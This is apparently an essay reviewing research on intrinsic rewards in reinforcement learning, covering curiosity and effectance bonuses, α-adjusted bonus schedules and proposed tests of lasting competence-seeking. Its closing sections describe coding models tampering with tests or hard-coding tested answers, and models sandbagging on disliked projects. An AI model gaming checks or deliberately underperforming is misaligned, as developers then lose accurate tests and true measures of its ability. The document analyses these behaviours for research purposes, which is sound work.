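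In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Brown and Young fitted it to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It correctly predicted about 88 per cent of the clear preferences, while a version that used only the last goal predicted 77 per cent. A version that used both goals but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so which goals an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order.

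The old preferences probably lasted because nothing in the second stage weakened them. In the simplest case, the maze contained only the new goal, so the agent could not reach the old one and learn that it was now worthless. A retired sailor's longing for the sea might survive on land for the same reason. The model's equations imply that training would have reduced the old goal's value if it had been in the maze as an unrewarded distraction.

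Later training might act more on a taste for practice than on a taste for red diamonds, because an agent can practise in nearly any environment. That training should weaken the taste for practice if practising wastes time in the later stage, and preserve it if practising still helps, even if the taste will be useless after release. This is an extrapolation from coloured shapes, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network and at most two stages.

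### When a bonus competes with the task

The agents in the key and maze experiments got rewards only for their tasks. Other researchers reward exploration or competence directly and measure how this affects performance on the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, divides these rewards into those for learning about the environment, which it calls artificial curiosity, and those for achieving new goals or mastering skills. Researchers have tested curiosity rewards on ordinary tasks much more thoroughly than competence rewards, so much of the evidence about competence is indirect.

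*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared agents with and without a curiosity bonus on 61 Atari games. The bonus was high wherever the screen looked unfamiliar to the agent. It helped a lot in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, and hurt performance in *James Bond*. Overall, an agent with the bonus had a 49 per cent chance of beating one without it (95 per cent confidence interval 46 to 52).

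A simple maze experiment shows how the bonus can hurt performance. The goal was at the top, and the researchers scattered red dots along a corridor at the bottom, in new places each time. The dots earned no task reward, but agents kept receiving the bonus because the dots' positions changed. Agents with the bonus did worse than agents that received only the task reward.

Chen and colleagues' solution was to train two policies together. One maximises the task reward alone, and the other maximises

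(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

If the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the one without it, α rises and the bonus matters relatively less; otherwise α can fall. Agents trained this way had a 65 per cent chance of beating those without a bonus. In most games α rose, so the agents moved from exploring to collecting points, but in some, such as *Carnival*, α fell late in training and the score then improved.

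The researchers also tried gradually reducing the bonus during training. Across the games, this worked better than keeping it constant, though not as well as adjusting α. In the games where curiosity was useful, reducing the bonus lowered the average score from 427 to 384 on a standardised scale, but both estimates were so imprecise that the difference means little. Chen and colleagues measured only scores, so we cannot tell whether agents kept seeking novelty after the bonus shrank.

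Experiments with language-model agents differ on how much the size of a bonus matters. In *What You Think is What You See* (2026), which trained agents that use images as well as text, a curiosity weight between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best, and a weight of 0.5 distracted the agents from their task. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that halving or doubling the bonus on a simulated chemistry task mainly changed how training progressed, with about the same final performance. Agents trained without any bonus stopped improving at a lower level, but because they never had one, the comparison does not show what happens when an agent loses its bonus.

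*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) uses a bonus modelled on White's effectance. An agent in a grid had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a target. It received this small bonus whenever its action changed its position, the direction it faced or what it carried, and the bonus never faded with repetition. Two other bonuses rewarded it for visiting unfamiliar situations and for being close to the target.

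| Training | Average score, key and door | Average score, corridor of rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| All three bonuses, equal and constant | 0 | 0 |
| Effectance first, then novelty, then closeness | 0 | 0 |
| Closeness first, then novelty, then effectance | 0 | 0.63 |
| Best schedule found by an evolutionary search | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba scored the finished agents on the task alone, so the zeros mean that agents trained with badly chosen bonuses never completed it. One possible reason is that an agent can collect two of the bonuses at every time step by turning on the spot near the target, whereas completing the task ends the episode. This resembles the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, in which the agent stays at a useful step.

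Effectance may not be the main cause of the failures, since the schedule that ended with effectance did fairly well in the corridor, while the one that ended with closeness failed completely. The study did not test the bonuses one at a time, so we can't tell from its results. It was also small, with ten training runs for each condition. Two of the four search methods found schedules that failed in seven of ten runs in the corridor.

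Better training would not necessarily prevent such failures. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, proved that an agent following the best policy for some bonuses would choose an entertaining display over useful knowledge. In their example, a machine has an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off, or keep the display on and never find out. The display responds to the agent's button presses with digits and colours, in a way the agent already understands.

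One of the rewards analysed is for empowerment, which here means how much the agent's actions influence what it will observe. The agent can control one bit (binary digit) on every second step while the display is on, and nothing while it is off. Keeping the display on therefore earns half a bit per step on average, and inspecting the machine earns nothing. Every policy that maximises this reward skips the inspection.

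An agent rewarded for having control would resemble the babies who smiled at a mobile they could move, except that its interest would never fade. Unlike White's effectance, this reward has no stopping point within a situation. A learning-progress reward would fade once the agent had nothing left to learn about the mobile.

### The experiment that would test lasting competence-seeking

None of these experiments trains an agent on a competence reward, removes the reward, and then tests whether the agent still seeks competence. No such study seems to have been published, though one could easily have been overlooked. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes related future work on an agent that would develop skill at controlling its movements before it pursued any goals. The purpose is to find out whether early skill helps an agent adapt.

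A direct test could compare two groups of agents that learn the same tasks equally well, one of which is also rewarded for learning progress. The agents would have to choose for themselves when to practise. In CURIOUS, the designers' formula makes that choice, so removing the formula would end the behaviour. After training, the researchers would offer both groups a new skill that takes time to learn and does not help with the task. If the agents rewarded for learning progress practised it more, even when this lowered their task reward, training would have given them a tendency to seek competence.

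The new skill would have to differ from anything in training. Otherwise the agents might only be repeating old habits, as the key collector may have been. The agents would also have to be able to learn within an episode after training stopped, or they would have no opportunity to pursue improvement.

It would be useful to run the test both with the agents' parameters fixed and with training continuing on the task reward alone. In the first case, a learned tendency to practise could last indefinitely. In the second, it should fade if practice regularly lowers the task reward, though Brown and Young's results suggest it might survive if the later training rarely offers a chance to practise.

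### Whether language models seek skill or a pass

Developers reward language models for solving difficult problems, often by checking whether a program passes its tests or an answer is correct. A model trained this way might come to value doing the work well, or it might come to value passing by any means. Ordinary success is consistent with either value, but reward hacking, in which an agent gets the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, fits only the second.

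Coding models sometimes tamper with the tests that check their programs, or write code that gives the right answers only for the tested cases.

A model that valued the skill itself would have little reason to cheat, because cheating removes the chance to use the skill. Cheating is therefore evidence that a model does not strongly desire competence. The model may still have a weak desire for it, since people who love chess sometimes cheat at it. Cheating also does not prove that a model wants to pass, because training may only have made cheating a habit.

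A model might also deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it might write worse programs when told they are part of a project it has learned to object to, even though they require the same skills as other programs it writes well.

A general desire to perform well would apply to both kinds of program, so something else would have to outweigh it. The model could still have that desire, just as people sometimes do poor work on projects they disapprove of but still want to be good at their jobs.

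Competence-seeking is harder to measure from performance because models may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A poor result could therefore reflect either a lack of ability or a lack of effort. A good result is also ambiguous, since the model may be pursuing some goal other than doing well.

Another approach is to offer a model two tasks and see which it chooses, much as Clay and colleagues let people choose the difficulty of their addition problems. But a model could prefer the harder task for several reasons. It might have learned that hard problems usually brought more reward, it might be imitating people who say they enjoy a challenge, or it might expect the harder task to impress the user more.

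Such a preference could not easily be a desire for lasting improvement, because a released model with fixed parameters does not become more skilled from one conversation to the next unless it keeps notes or its developers train it further. It can learn within a single conversation, though, so researchers could let it choose between a puzzle it has already mastered and one it is still getting better at. They would have to tell it that nobody will grade either puzzle, and give it a simple errand to finish for the user at the same time. If it repeatedly left the errand for the puzzle it was getting better at, and moved on once it had mastered that puzzle, its behaviour would look much more like competence motivation than the key collector's did.
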